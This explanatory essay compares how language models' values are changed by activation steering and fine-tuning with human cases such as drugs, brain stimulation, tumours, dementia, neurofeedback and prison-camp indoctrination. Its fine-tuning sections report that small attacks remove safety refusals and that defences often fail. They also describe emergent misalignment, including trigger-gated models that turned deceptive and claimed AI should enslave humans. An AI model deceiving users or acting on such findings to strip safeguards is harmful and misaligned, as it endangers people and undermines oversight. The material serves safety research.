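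Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of such disorders in 15.4 per cent of 253 patients taking dopamine agonists and 6.9 per cent of 217 patients who weren't. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they would produce one extra case for about every 12 patients treated:

1 / (0.154 − 0.069) ≈ 12.

Doctors had chosen who received the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Other evidence suggests that the drugs contribute to the disorders. Among the 156 patients whom Binck and colleagues followed for two years, the disorders became more common in those taking agonists. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, which compared 613 patients with 179 people without the disease, found that the risk rose with the dose. An impulse-control disorder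 was present in 12.7 per cent of the patients and 1.6 per cent of the comparison group. Patients with these disorders or similar compulsive behaviours were more likely to have had such problems before, so the drugs may act partly by strengthening existing tendencies.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45 per cent of patients reported at least one impulsive behaviour from a list that included binge eating and excessive hobbies, but only 4.2 per cent reported pathological gambling. Most of the behaviours were less common in people who had stopped taking agonists, which suggests that the behaviours often fade when the drug is withdrawn. The survey can't show this directly because it didn't follow the same people over time.

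The drug would be a very unreliable way to attack someone's values, because nobody can choose whether a patient will take up gambling or shopping, and most patients develop neither habit. It is still relevant to the comparison with models because an ordinary pill can change what some people spend their money and time on without giving them any reason to change.

Serotonin, another chemical signal, is more closely connected to moral judgement. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) describes a 2010 experiment by Crockett and colleagues with citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs serotonin's action between brain cells. Each volunteer took citalopram, a second drug and a placebo on separate occasions, without knowing which was which. They then judged dilemmas such as whether it is permissible to push one man in front of a trolley to save five others.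 On citalopram, people were less likely to approve of harming one person to save many. The change appeared only in emotionally vivid cases, and almost entirely in people who scored high on a test of empathy.

This could mean that the drug made people care more about the victim, or that it made them more inclined to say no to anything unpleasant. Siegel and Crockett favour the second kind of explanation, in which serotonin strengthens an automatic tendency to hold back. They cite an experiment by Pastötter and colleagues in which negative emotions made people more likely to answer "no", whether they were asked if harming one person was permissible or if refraining was. Asking people on citalopram the same question with the wording reversed would be a useful test. Researchers had a similar worry about steered language models, since a general shift towards "yes" can look like detection of an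 injected thought.

Hypothetical dilemmas are also a weak guide to how people act, as *Normal Human Variation* pointed out about the early evidence on citalopram. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) therefore studied decisions about inflicting pain. Citalopram made people more averse to harm, both to themselves and to others, which fits a general dislike of pain better than a specifically moral change.

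Siegel and Crockett also describe experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Lowering people's serotonin made them reject unfair offers more often, and giving them citalopram made them reject fewer. Neither treatment changed how fair they thought the offers were. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with the refusal direction, the subject's response to a wrong can change while its recognition of the wrong stays the same.

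### Precision, reversal and access

| Method | What the operator can target | What happens afterwards | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Any computed pattern of activations | The original model is unchanged | The model's weights |
| Electrodes in the brain | A small site, sometimes with no effect 5 mm away | Acute effects can end with the current; some reported changes last | Surgery |
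| Magnetic stimulation | An area near the surface of the brain | The effect wears off | A coil at the person's head |
| Dopamine agonists | Cells that respond to dopamine, across the brain | Impulsive behaviour seems to become less common after stopping | Regular doses |
| Citalopram | Serotonin signalling across the brain | The immediate effect fades as the drug leaves the body | One dose or more |

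The human methods trade precision against ease of access. An electrode can target one site and not another a few millimetres away, but implanting it requires opening the skull. A pill needs no surgery, and in principle someone could give it without the person's knowledge, but it can't target one group of cells. Focused ultrasound might eventually ease this trade-off, because it can reach deep areas through the skull. Anyone who has a model's weights can steer it without either limitation, and the model can't refuse consent or leave the laboratory.

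Reversal is also less complete in a person than in a model. Steering leaves no trace in the model once it stops, but a patient whose mania ends still has his debts and perhaps a damaged marriage, and he may remember how the mania felt. Those memories could change him further or make him more careful.

Adaptive deep brain stimulation is a somewhat closer parallel to activation steering. It records brain activity and adjusts the current in response, much as Lu and colleagues' steering intervened only when a model's activations fell below a minimum. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30 per cent of the researchers interviewed discussed unwanted effects on personality and identity, including mania in patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. One worried that somebody might manipulate a patient's personality through the device,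 accidentally or maliciously. Security researchers have studied the risk of unauthorised access to implanted medical devices, including brain stimulators. But someone who gained control of a stimulator could act only through its existing electrodes, and control alone wouldn't let them compute which setting would produce a chosen value in the patient.

### Whether patients recognise the state as their own

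People can experience an artificially induced state as their own. The man who wanted to roll his tongue described the desire as his own, although he knew that surgeons were stimulating his brain. Parvizi's patients felt determined and sensed that there was something to be determined about. But *Losing Meaning* reports that some patients with deep brain stimulation felt alienated or "like a robot", though how often the treatment causes such feelings is disputed. A patient whose stimulation brings back his earlier character may feel more like himself with the device on.

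Feeling that a motive is one's own is therefore a poor guide to where it came from. Someone in a manic state may also not see that anything is wrong. The Dutch patient regained his insight only when the doctors changed the current. Language models also usually fail to notice steering without special training.

Deep brain stimulation can affect both whether a patient is able to decide and which treatment a competent patient chooses. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, argue that because stimulation is reversible, doctors should use these effects to help patients decide, by finding out which treatment they authentically prefer. This is easiest when the patient is competent in only one state, on or off, as the Dutch man was. If a patient is competent in both states but wants different things in each, doctors need some further reason to treat one answer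 as more authentic.

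## How fine-tuning removes safety training

A fine-tuned model keeps its new behaviour until someone reloads the old weights or trains it again, so fine-tuning can change a model's values. Steering only overrides them while it is being applied.

### One rule, two directions

The developer who trains a model to refuse and the attacker who trains it to comply use the same rule:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

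This is the ordinary training rule, with a minus sign because the score is now a loss, which training should reduce. It works equally well whether the wanted reply is a refusal or an answer.

Take a model that chooses between tea and coffee and has learned to prefer tea. The strength of its preference is

log-odds = log(probability of tea / probability of coffee),

which is 0 if it picks each drink half the time. Log-odds of 2 mean that it picks tea 88 per cent of the time. If retraining lowers them by 4, to −2, it picks tea only 12 per cent of the time. Whether the preference survives depends on its margin, which is how far above 0 it started:

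| Log-odds at the start | Picks tea at the start | Picks tea after a shift of −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The models in the last two rows both nearly always pick tea at the start. After the same retraining, one picks it about half the time, while the other still has a clear preference. Ordinary tests of behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how much retraining a disposition will survive.

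Wide margins are also slow to build. Suppose we adjust the log-odds directly, using the usual loss and a step size of 1. Each step towards tea adds the probability of coffee to the log-odds, and each step towards coffee subtracts the probability of tea. At log-odds of 6, a step towards tea adds only 0.0025, while a step towards coffee subtracts 0.9975. Going from 2 to 6 takes about 400 steps, and going back takes about four.

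Real models are more complicated, because many weights affect each preference and each weight affects many other things. But the example shows why training can be much easier to undo than to do. The corrections are tiny when the model already gives the desired reply and large when it assigns that reply a low probability.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, work out a related case, a model with a single weight and a different loss. The number of retraining steps it needs is

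log(starting loss / target loss) / (−2 log(1 − step size)),

rounded up. With a step size of 0.1, each step cuts the loss by 19 per cent, so a starting loss ten times higher adds only about 11 steps. A wider margin helps here too, but not by much.

### How little retraining is enough

Researchers have known since 2023 that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) recount that Qi's earlier work did this with a few harmful examples, and that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakened refusals too. They also tracked a fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates and 87.9 per cent after six.

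Newer open-weight models have the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models they tested scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on each. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage, leaving Llama 3 8B Instruct with an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to retrain as smaller models from the same families.

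When the researchers stopped requiring attacked models to stay competent, the version of one Qwen model that looked most harmful scored 18 per cent on a test of knowledge and reasoning, down from 59 per cent. As with steering, an attack can damage a model's abilities without giving it a new disposition.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals because the weights that produce them also affect other behaviour. Training a model to summarise documents, for instance, can change those weights unintentionally. If the model was only slightly more likely to refuse a request than to comply, that change might be enough to make it comply.

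### Refusals that last a few words

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training is easy to undo because it mostly changes how a reply begins. They compared chat models with the same models before safety training. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how far the two versions' predictions for the next token differed:

difference = sum over all tokens of *p* log(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the chat model's probability for a token and *q* is the earlier version's. Suppose there are only two ways to open a reply, and the chat model refuses 90 per cent of the time and the earlier version 10 per cent. The difference is then 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76. If the two versions agree about a later word, the difference there is 0. In the real models, the difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for the rest of the answer.

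Two further experiments fit this explanation. A Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its replies with an apology and a refusal. Even without being trained to refuse, the model had learned from its training text how a refusal usually continues. When the researchers started chat models' replies with the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as the opening got longer.

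Safety training encourages this shortcut. People who write example replies don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. When developers instead reward or penalise a model's own replies, they rarely penalise a model that always opens with a refusal for what it would have written after a different opening.

During the fine-tuning attack, the gradient was also largest for the opening words. This would be expected from the tea example, because the chat model assigned a very low probability to a compliant opening. The attack therefore undid safety training at the opening words, where that training had changed the model's predictions most.

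Safety training can affect more than the opening words of a reply. Qi and colleagues added examples in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal, and this often made models more robust to attacks on the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) got a deeper effect by training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of harmful replies, its measure of how strongly the model suppressed them rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. Deeper refusals may still be vulnerable to retraining. To counter fine-tuning attacks, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning can change the opening words. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose this limit, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

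A refusal that depends on the first few words of the response reflects a rather thin value. Someone who cares about preventing harm can stop if they realise halfway through a sentence that they are giving dangerous advice, but a shallowly trained model often carries on, although it would have refused had its response begun differently.

### Removing an ability instead

An attacker's job is easier if the model still has the abilities it refuses to use, because the attacker doesn't have to teach it anything new. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities that remain intact. Further training can quickly bring those abilities back into use.

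O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring the ability during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. The resulting models did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data, but no better than chance on one test of the missing subject.

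The filtered models resisted relearning the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it soon undid a safeguard that the researchers had added after pretraining.

However, filtering doesn't change a model's values. A model that can't answer because it never learned the subject isn't refusing to help. O'Brien and colleagues hadn't trained these models as chat assistants, so the models had no refusals for an attacker to remove. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it.

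The same approach seems not to work for dispositions. Models that other researchers had pretrained without toxic or harmful text were not consistently harder to attack, and were sometimes easier. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because scientific knowledge, such as virology, is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge.

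Rosati and colleagues dispute that missing information explains the filtered models' resistance. Two different sets of weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to training. When the researchers replaced the filtered model's weights with an equivalent set, it learned its training questions as well as the unfiltered model did in the same number of steps. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one by replacing its weights with an equivalent set.

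This is a good reason not to treat slow relearning as proof that knowledge is absent. But on questions not used in training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for the filtered model as released. Part of the gap may be real, though three short runs per model aren't enough to confirm it. The criticism also applies to values, since a disposition that resists one form of retraining may just be stored in a way that makes that form slow.

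### How well the defences hold

Tamper resistance is the degree to which safety behaviour survives deliberate changes to a model's weights or activations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), reports that fine-tuning can undo ordinary safeguards within dozens of steps. Developers of special defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best of these defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

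The strength of the test explains at least some of this discrepancy. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, and it lowered a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, none of the defences tuned this way kept the score below 0.82. With only the first result, the model's refusals would seem very stable.

A defence can also work partly by making the model worse. TAR lowered a Llama model's worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the knowledge test had fallen from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from not giving answers in the requested format.

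Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that two published defences against fine-tuning could fail against simpler attacks that need no fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge was still in the models. Similarly, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that methods for making a trained model forget tend to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

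Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase how much fine-tuning and data an attacker needs. Developers seldom measure that amount before releasing a model. The review found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

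### The pull of earlier training

None of this means that everything about a model is easy to change. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that when they fine-tuned a safety-trained model further, it tended to drift back towards the behaviour it had learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, so the softer one stretches further:

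force = stiffness × stretch.

In the comparison, the size of a dataset corresponds to stiffness, and the change in how well the model fits that dataset corresponds to stretch. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, a small disturbance should change the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The exact ratio is unreliable because the proof treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, while real safety training and attacks come one after the other.

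In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the effects of safety training faded quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. This tendency to revert was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, and more safety training didn't remove it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that, in these experiments, models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when they were then trained on bad ones.

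A wide margin can shrink faster than a narrow one and still remain wider. In the tea example, the first step towards coffee lowers log-odds of 6 by 0.9975 and log-odds of 2 by 0.88, yet the model that started at 6 keeps the higher log-odds throughout. Real models could behave differently, because safety training and retraining both change weights that serve many purposes.

Hossain and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether any effect of safety training survives an attack. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, while the version without the later stages of training scored 0.84. Qwen3-4B scored lower partly because it refused more often and partly because its answers were worse. In the Llama 3 family, the models with the later training usually ended up more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers and not because they refused less.

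Models therefore have some stable tendencies, but these seem to come mainly from pretraining. Models learn to refuse late in training, from comparatively little data, so refusals are a poor guide to how stable a model's dispositions are in general.

### When narrow training spreads

The attacks described so far aim at refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects far from the training. They trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, though they sometimes behaved well. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2025, *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*).

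The models also behaved differently from models that had been jailbroken into accepting harmful requests. Losing refusals and becoming malicious are therefore separate changes, although fine-tuning can cause either. A developer who trains a model on a seemingly unrelated task may change more of its other behavior than an attacker who removes its refusals.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment didn't appear. So the code alone could hardly have caused the misalignment. The cause was apparently what the examples implied about the motives of whoever was writing the code. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. These models misbehaved broadly only with the trigger, so a test that left it out would have missed the change.

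The training may work by strengthening a character the model can already play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's activations that four unrelated subjects shared before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. Because the experiment both removed and created the effect, it provides stronger evidence than a correlation would.

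Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that after narrow training, some questions drew out much more misalignment than others. They could partly predict how badly the model would answer a question from its activations on that question before the training, which also suggests that the training builds on something already in the model.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises most explanations for relying on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's activations. It instead examines whether the narrow and broad cases already look similar to the model before fine-tuning, in which case the spread would be ordinary generalisation. The two accounts may be compatible, since a shared character is one way bad code and bad advice could resemble each other.

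Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models can have the same overall rate of misalignment and misbehave in entirely different ways. Its benchmark was applied to eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets. It compares each case with harmless training and checks whether the model has simply become less capable, because a damaged model could otherwise be mistaken for a malicious one.

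A model's honesty, concern for users and careful programming seem to depend partly on a shared representation of what kind of character is replying. If the model stored them separately, training it to write bad code should have changed only its code. Steering along the Assistant Axis likewise changed several traits at once. Such links let a small amount of training do widespread damage. If a fine-tuned model gives bad answers to ten different moral questions, training may have changed only one disposition, so the answers aren't independent signs that its values were weak.

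## Lasting changes to human values from injury, disease, conditioning and coercion

The effects of drugs and stimulators mostly last only as long as the drug or the current continues, so they are closer to steering than to fine-tuning. Brain damage can change people permanently, and some kinds of training may do so too. Captors have also tried to convert prisoners by controlling their lives for months or years.

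### A tumour that came back

In 2000 an American schoolteacher, who remembered no earlier sexual interest in children, began collecting pornography that included images of them. He then made advances to his young stepdaughter, and a court convicted him of child molestation. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he failed a treatment programme because he couldn't stop asking for sexual favours. The day before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe.

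His neurologists, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, published the case in 2003. According to Pernu and Elzein's *From Neuroscience to Law* (2020), after surgeons removed the tumour, the man completed a programme for sexual addiction and eventually went home to his family. A year later the headaches returned and he was secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and the urges subsided after surgeons removed it again.

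The man's behaviour changed three times as the tumour changed, which would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated. He also failed one treatment programme while he had the tumour and completed another when he did not, so treatment alone is unlikely to explain his recovery.

It is less clear what the tumour changed. Burns told reporters that it might have released urges the man already had, and Swerdlow said the man knew he was doing wrong. Suppose a person acts on an urge only when it is stronger than his restraint. With an urge of 3 and a restraint of 5, he doesn't act. He would act if a tumour either lowered his restraint to 2 or raised his urge to 6. Someone who sees only his behaviour can't tell which of the two changed, just as a missing refusal doesn't show whether a model has stopped marking the request as harmful.

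Reduced restraint seems to explain most similar cases. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, collected 64 cases of people who behaved sexually towards children after brain damage or disease. Most had also become impulsive in other ways, such as stealing, overeating or propositioning adults. Joyal concludes that the damage usually caused a general loss of inhibition rather than a new sexual interest. Only five of the 26 people whose histories covered earlier sexual interest in children had any on record, but the true number may be higher because people hide such interests.

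Similar injuries can also change people in opposite ways. Pernu and Elzein describe a man with a history of violence who became docile, sociable and inappropriately cheerful after damaging his prefrontal cortex in a suicide attempt. *Treatment of Psychiatric Symptoms Associated With a Frontal Lobe Tumor* describes a patient whose aggression stopped almost as soon as surgeons removed a tumour. He had refused his psychiatric drugs in the weeks before the operation without getting worse, so a change of medication is an unlikely explanation.

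Hardly anyone doubts that values depend on the brain, but Pernu and Elzein warn against treating every difference between brains as an explanation of behaviour. The timing of these cases makes them more informative than a scan of a criminal's brain. They show that a physical change can alter someone's conduct for months without giving him any reason to act differently, and that undoing the change can restore his earlier conduct.

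### Losing concern for others in dementia

Frontotemporal dementia, in which the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes waste away, affects behaviour more widely. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense* (2013), about half of patients behave sociopathically. They lose empathy and break social rules they used to follow, although their memory stays relatively intact.

Dementia of any kind can get people into trouble with the law, so Alzheimer's disease makes a useful comparison. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* compared the two diseases in 220 Swedish patients, using diagnoses that pathologists had confirmed. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* (2025) gives figures from Liljegren and colleagues:

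| | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal behaviour | 42% | 14.9% |
| Socially inappropriate behaviour | 74.8% | 56.4% |
| Repeated criminal acts, among those with any | 82% | 53.3% |

People with Alzheimer's disease tend to offend out of confusion, for instance by trespassing or mismanaging money. If their rate of offending roughly reflects the effect of dementia in general, frontotemporal dementia adds about 27 percentage points to that rate. Among patients with frontotemporal dementia, criminal behaviour also depended on which protein had built up in the brain. This is further evidence that the cause was physical, since patients can't feel which protein they have.

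Frontotemporal dementia seems to damage both self-control and concern for others. Some patients have lost control more than they have lost their values. *Case report* (2024), on criminal responsibility in this disease, says that patients may understand what they are doing and occasionally admit that it is wrong, but have damage to the circuits that would normally stop them. It also lists loss of sympathy or empathy as a symptom. Someone who no longer minds when other people suffer has lost a value, even if he can still say what rule he is breaking.

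Behaviour can improve without the patient's brain or values recovering. *Criminal minds in dementia* (2025) combined studies from several countries and found that people early in the disease showed more criminal behaviour than the general population, but that this declined after diagnosis. The disease gets worse over time, so the decline probably reflects supervision or growing disability. For example, a patient may stop shoplifting only because he now lives in a care home.

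Brain damage is more like deleting part of a model's weights than retraining it, because nobody chose the values these patients ended up with. Fine-tuning optimises a score that somebody picked, whereas a tumour affects whatever tissue is near it. Even someone willing to injure a brain deliberately wouldn't know where to do it. *Acquired Pedophilia* (2023), a set of expert guidelines, lists causal damage in many different places, though these may all belong to one network. A neurosurgeon told CBS News that he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but had never seen one turn someone into a paedophile.

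### Rewarding a pattern of brain activity

Decoded neurofeedback lets researchers choose the target. They scan a person's brain and reward a particular pattern of activity, without telling the person what the pattern is or what it does. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, used it to change how much people liked certain faces. The procedure had five steps:

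1. Each person rated 400 faces from 1 to 10.
2. They rated 240 of the faces again in a scanner, which estimates brain activity from changes in the blood. The researchers fitted a decoder, a formula that predicts a person's rating from activity in their cingulate cortex.
3. On each training trial, the person saw one of 15 faces they had rated as neutral. The instruction was then to regulate their brain activity somehow so as to make a green disc as large as possible.
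4. The decoder turned the activity from the next six seconds into an estimated rating, which set the size of the disc. A larger disc earned more money.
5. After three days of this, the person rated the faces again.

The decoder is a weighted sum,

estimated rating = *w* · *a* + *b*,

where *a* lists the activity of small blocks of brain tissue, *w* lists their weights and *b* is the person's average rating. The real decoders used about 220 blocks. Suppose there are only two, with *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 5. The researchers wanted 12 people to like the faces more and another 12 to like them less, so they made the disc proportional to the estimated rating for the first group and to 11 minus the estimated rating for the second:

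| Activity of the two blocks | Estimated rating | Disc size when training for more liking | Disc size when training for less liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Neurofeedback can reward the difference between the two blocks, unlike an electrode that raises both together. In the real experiment, average activity in the cingulate cortex did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the pattern of activity seems to have mattered rather than its overall level.

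Training took about an hour a day in the scanner. Over the three days, each person completed roughly 490 trials and saw each face about 32 times. Afterwards, one group liked the 15 faces more than before and the other liked them less. For a before-and-after comparison, an effect size follows from the reported *t* statistic and the number of people *n*:

average change / standard deviation of the changes = *t* / √*n*.

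This gives 4.78 / √12, or about 1.4, for the increase and 3.31 / √12, or about 1.0, for the decrease. Both are large but imprecise, because each group had 12 people. They aren't comparable with the 0.35 for brain stimulation and moral judgement, because that figure uses a different standard deviation.

The most convincing feature of the design is that both groups had the same instructions and the same kind of reward. They earned about the same amount, yet their ratings of the faces moved in opposite directions. If money had simply made people like the faces they saw before earning it, both groups' ratings should have risen. Ratings of 15 other neutral faces left out of the training did not change significantly. Neither did the ratings from a control group of six, who saw the same faces outside the scanner with discs of random size.

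People whose brain activity had moved further in the rewarded direction tended to change their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.78 across both groups. Part of this correlation arose because the groups were pushed in opposite directions, but it was still 0.57 after Shibata and colleagues removed that effect. None of the participants worked out what the disc measured. After the researchers explained the two groups, participants guessed which one they had been in no better than chance.

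We don't know how long the new preferences last, because the final ratings came only 20 minutes after the last training session. *Maintenance of Voluntary Self-regulation Learned through Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback* found that a small group of people could still control the activity of a trained brain region 14 months later. But that control is a skill people use when asked, whereas a changed preference would have to persist without prompting.

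### How close this comes to training a model

Among methods for changing people, decoded neurofeedback is probably the closest to training on an internal objective. The score depends directly on brain activity, and the person doesn't need to know what it measures. The gradient of the estimated rating with respect to that activity is easy to compute, because it equals the decoder's weight vector, *w*.

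However, this gradient covers only the last stage of the calculation. Researchers can use it to work out how the activity should change, but not which connections between brain cells would have to change to produce it. In a model, they could trace the gradient back to every weight and adjust it, but with a person they can only show a disc every 20 seconds and wait for the brain to find the pattern by trial and error. Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021) say in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* that how the brain does this remains unclear, but that one plausible mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which rewarded activity becomes more likely.

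The person also has to cooperate, because small head movements can spoil the decoding and someone who doesn't care about the disc has no reason to try to enlarge it. Few research groups have been able to run such experiments. Besides faces, the experiments in the collection targeted fear, people's confidence in their own judgements and the link between a colour and a pattern of lines, but none targeted a moral value.

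Neutral faces were also an easy target. In the example of the model that prefers tea, they correspond to log-odds near 0, where a small push either way creates a preference. Making someone dislike their own child's face would be a much harder test of whether the method can overturn something a person values.

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of the result on faces, and the evidence for neurofeedback in medicine is weak. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* (2019) reports that symptoms improved after three days of decoded neurofeedback, but calls this tentative and recommends larger, placebo-controlled, double-blind trials. *Neurofeedback interventions for obsessive-compulsive and related disorders* (Zhang, Trambaiolli and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of conventional neurofeedback, which mostly trains the overall activity of a region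 or a brain rhythm. Samples were small, and controls and follow-up were often poor. In one double-blind trial, patients who received real feedback improved modestly more than the controls, although they became no better at regulating the target region, so something other than the intended brain change may have helped them. In *Self-blame in major depression* (2023), conventional neurofeedback did no better than psychological strategies that patients practised by themselves.

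These studies don't refute Shibata and colleagues, who trained groups in opposite directions and so ruled out many general effects of being in a scanner and trying hard. *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning* (2020) reviews the continuing dispute over whether people can learn from neurofeedback without any awareness of what they are learning. If participants partly sensed what the disc rewarded but couldn't put it into words, the training would be less like changing weights and more like teaching.

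### Compliance in Korean prison camps

During the Korean War, the Chinese wanted American prisoners to accept communism, and many Americans feared that the Chinese had found a way to "brainwash" people. Of the 235 US Air Force men who came home from Chinese captivity, about half had faced attempts to extort false confessions.

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953. According to the blog Global Dashboard, he found that a prisoner was first led to admit something minor, such as that America had faults. The prisoner then wrote and signed a list of faults, and later shared it in a group discussion or a radio broadcast. Schein said that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether, while most did things that seemed trivial to them but were useful to the Chinese.

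If any collaboration counts as a failure, nearly all the prisoners failed, much as all 21 models did in Hossain and colleagues' tests of fine-tuning. But a prisoner could collaborate without being converted. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein concludes that the feared brainwashing was intensive indoctrination. Hinkle and Wolff (1956), in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, describe capable prisoners who made plainly untrue confessions. A man who signs a statement he knows to be false has changed what he says but not what he believes. If he takes it back once he is safe, the coercion was more like activation steering than fine-tuning.

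*The Manipulation of Human Behavior* notes that some investigators were impressed by how well prisoners' long-established values held up under coercion. The captors won fewer lasting converts than one might have expected, given that they controlled almost everything around the prisoners.

Converts are much harder to count than collaborators. Interviews with men who came home leave out anyone who chose to stay, who would be among the most likely converts. Soldiers also had good reasons to profess communist sympathies in the camp and to hide them after returning home in the 1950s. Researchers would have had to follow the men for years to find out what they really believed. Studies of other groups are not a simple substitute. Lifton (1957), in *Chinese Communist "Thought Reform"*, studied Western civilians, whose circumstances differed from those of soldiers in a prison camp.

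### Which features have human counterparts

| Feature | Fine-tuning | Tumour or dementia | Decoded neurofeedback | Coercive re-education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Any behaviour that a score can capture | None | A pattern that a decoder can recognise | The captors' political beliefs |
| Feedback signal | A rate of change for every weight | None | The size of a disc, once every 20 seconds | What the prisoner says, writes and signs |
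| Time | A few updates can be enough to remove refusals | Usually months or years | Three days for faces | Months or years |
| Side effects | Can damage abilities or change unrelated behaviour | Often a general loss of restraint, along with other symptoms | Little known | Fear, suffering and sometimes death |
| Reversibility | Complete, if somebody has kept the original weights | Surgery has reversed some tumour cases; dementia gets worse | Unknown; training in the opposite direction might work | Compliance can end with the pressure, but memories remain |
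| Copying of the result | Exact and unlimited | None | None, though researchers can reuse a target pattern | None, though captors can reuse the method |

Fine-tuning's chosen target and its feedback each have partial human counterparts, but no single method used on people provides both well. Neurofeedback measures brain activity, but researchers have used it only on narrow targets. Captors in the prison camps tried to change a whole political outlook, but they could judge their progress only by outward behaviour, which prisoners could fake. Fine-tuning also usually scores only a model's words, but the gradient reaches every weight that helped to produce them.

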